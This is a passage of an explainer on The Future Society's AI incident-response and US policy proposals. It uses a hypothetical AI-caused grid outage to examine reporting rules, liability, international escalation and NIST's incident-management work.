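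The utility knows at once that the power is out, but it may well not realize that AI was involved and log the cause as a scheduling error. TFS says incidents now surface mainly through journalism, social media and lawsuits. It recommends continuous monitoring of high-risk systems after release, automated reporting channels and periodic outside checks. An audit before release would have missed this fault because a later update introduced it. TFS also wants legal protection for employees who report hazards, so that a confidentiality agreement could not stop an engineer at the developer from reporting a problem they foresaw.

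Jeanmarie's plan would probably make reporting the outage mandatory, because it disrupted critical infrastructure. Under H.R. 9333, the companies could decide whether to report it. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires developers to report certain critical incidents, but it targets far worse events and would probably not cover a six-hour power outage.

The cause of an incident can be hard to find because the developer knows what changed in the model, the utility knows what happened on the grid, and their contracts may stop them from sharing this information. Each company, including the software firm between them, can plausibly blame the others. TFS recommends minimum duties for every company in the chain. For serious incidents where fault is impractical to prove, it suggests considering strict liability, under which a victim does not have to prove carelessness.

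Other utilities may be running the same agent on the same updated model, and somebody needs to warn them that day. The Future Society (TFS) finds the largest gap in the United States in this kind of response. California, New York and the EU now require incident reports, but *AI Security Policy*, the page that describes TFS's US programme, says "reporting is not response". TFS says no federal plan covers what happens when a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold. An outage like this one is a more ordinary emergency. Existing grid procedures would handle the blackout, but they would not necessarily tell anyone to roll back the model.

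**Involving other countries.** The software firm might also have customers in Ontario. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposed common criteria for deciding when an incident needs international coordination, while leaving each country free to respond under its own laws. Caio Machado, who works at TFS, co-wrote the paper. He and Gomez also wrote a shorter account, *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, which stresses that the criteria must cover patterns of incidents and take into account who has which data at each stage. One blackout in Ohio might not justify contacting the Canadian government, but five similar failures in three countries after the same update probably would, though only if someone had data on all five.

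TFS published a report on infrastructure for handling AI incidents in May 2026, and the Berkman Klein Center's *The Case for Cross-Border AI Incident Infrastructure* (2026) describes it as having six pillars. Two TFS articles in October covered rapid domestic detection and response, and channels for sharing warnings internationally.

The weak point in the Ohio case is the second step, because if the utility never realises that the model was at fault, no report goes to a database and nobody warns Ontario. Compulsory reporting does not solve this, since a company cannot report what it has not noticed. TFS's monitoring proposals matter more here than the database, but they are more expensive and would need legislation. TFS itself accepts that without enforcement, reporting rules document incidents faster but do not prevent them.

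### What NIST is doing about incidents

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration directed NIST to work with the AI and cybersecurity industries on standards, response frameworks and technical tools for incident teams. This was before TFS's proposal appeared in Bloomberg. TFS used that mandate as the starting point for an article urging the United States to build "playbooks" for AI failures.

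NIST held a workshop on the subject on 14 May 2026, by coincidence the day TFS published its cross-border report. The opening slides, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), separated attacks on AI systems from harm that AI systems cause through misuse or malfunction. Stealing a model belongs in the first group and the Ohio blackout in the second. NIST and CAISI plan to update cybersecurity guidance for attacks and to write new recommendations for misuse and malfunction, particularly where national security or public safety is at stake.

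The second piece of work is close to what TFS has been asking for, and it could answer Anthropic and Microsoft's complaint about definitions. But it will be guidance and won't require anyone to report anything. NIST lists speakers and panellists from organisations including CrowdStrike, Amazon Web Services, Google, the Frontier Model Forum and Partnership on AI. It lists none from TFS, though TFS may have been in the audience.

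### The US programme in late 2026

TFS now calls its US work "AI Security Policy". The older name, "U.S AI Governance", still appears in one menu on its website, and Jeanmarie's title still matched it in December 2025. TFS does not explain the change. "Security" is an easier word to use in Washington since the government dropped "safety" from the names of both NIST bodies, but the new programme also differs in substance.

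One of its two priorities is emergency preparedness. TFS says it works with federal officials, congressional staff and state agencies to test how well existing AI laws would work in a national security crisis. This is the clearest statement of its contact with Congress since the 2023 Roundtable, but TFS does not name any offices or bills that the claim could be checked against.

The other priority is verification, which means checking that companies and countries keep their promises about AI. TFS mentions tracking chips, monitoring electricity grids and giving AI agents cryptographic identities. A large training run needs thousands of chips and a lot of power, so a government that monitored both would have some idea of whether a developer was respecting an agreed limit. It would still need other evidence to know what the chips were computing.

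None of the 15 items that The Future Society posted between mid-February and early November 2026 is mainly about American policy. Seven are about European Union subjects such as the AI Act and European computing capacity. The other eight are about international agreements, cross-border incidents, or countries and regions such as Canada, India and Africa. Some would still affect the United States if governments adopted them.
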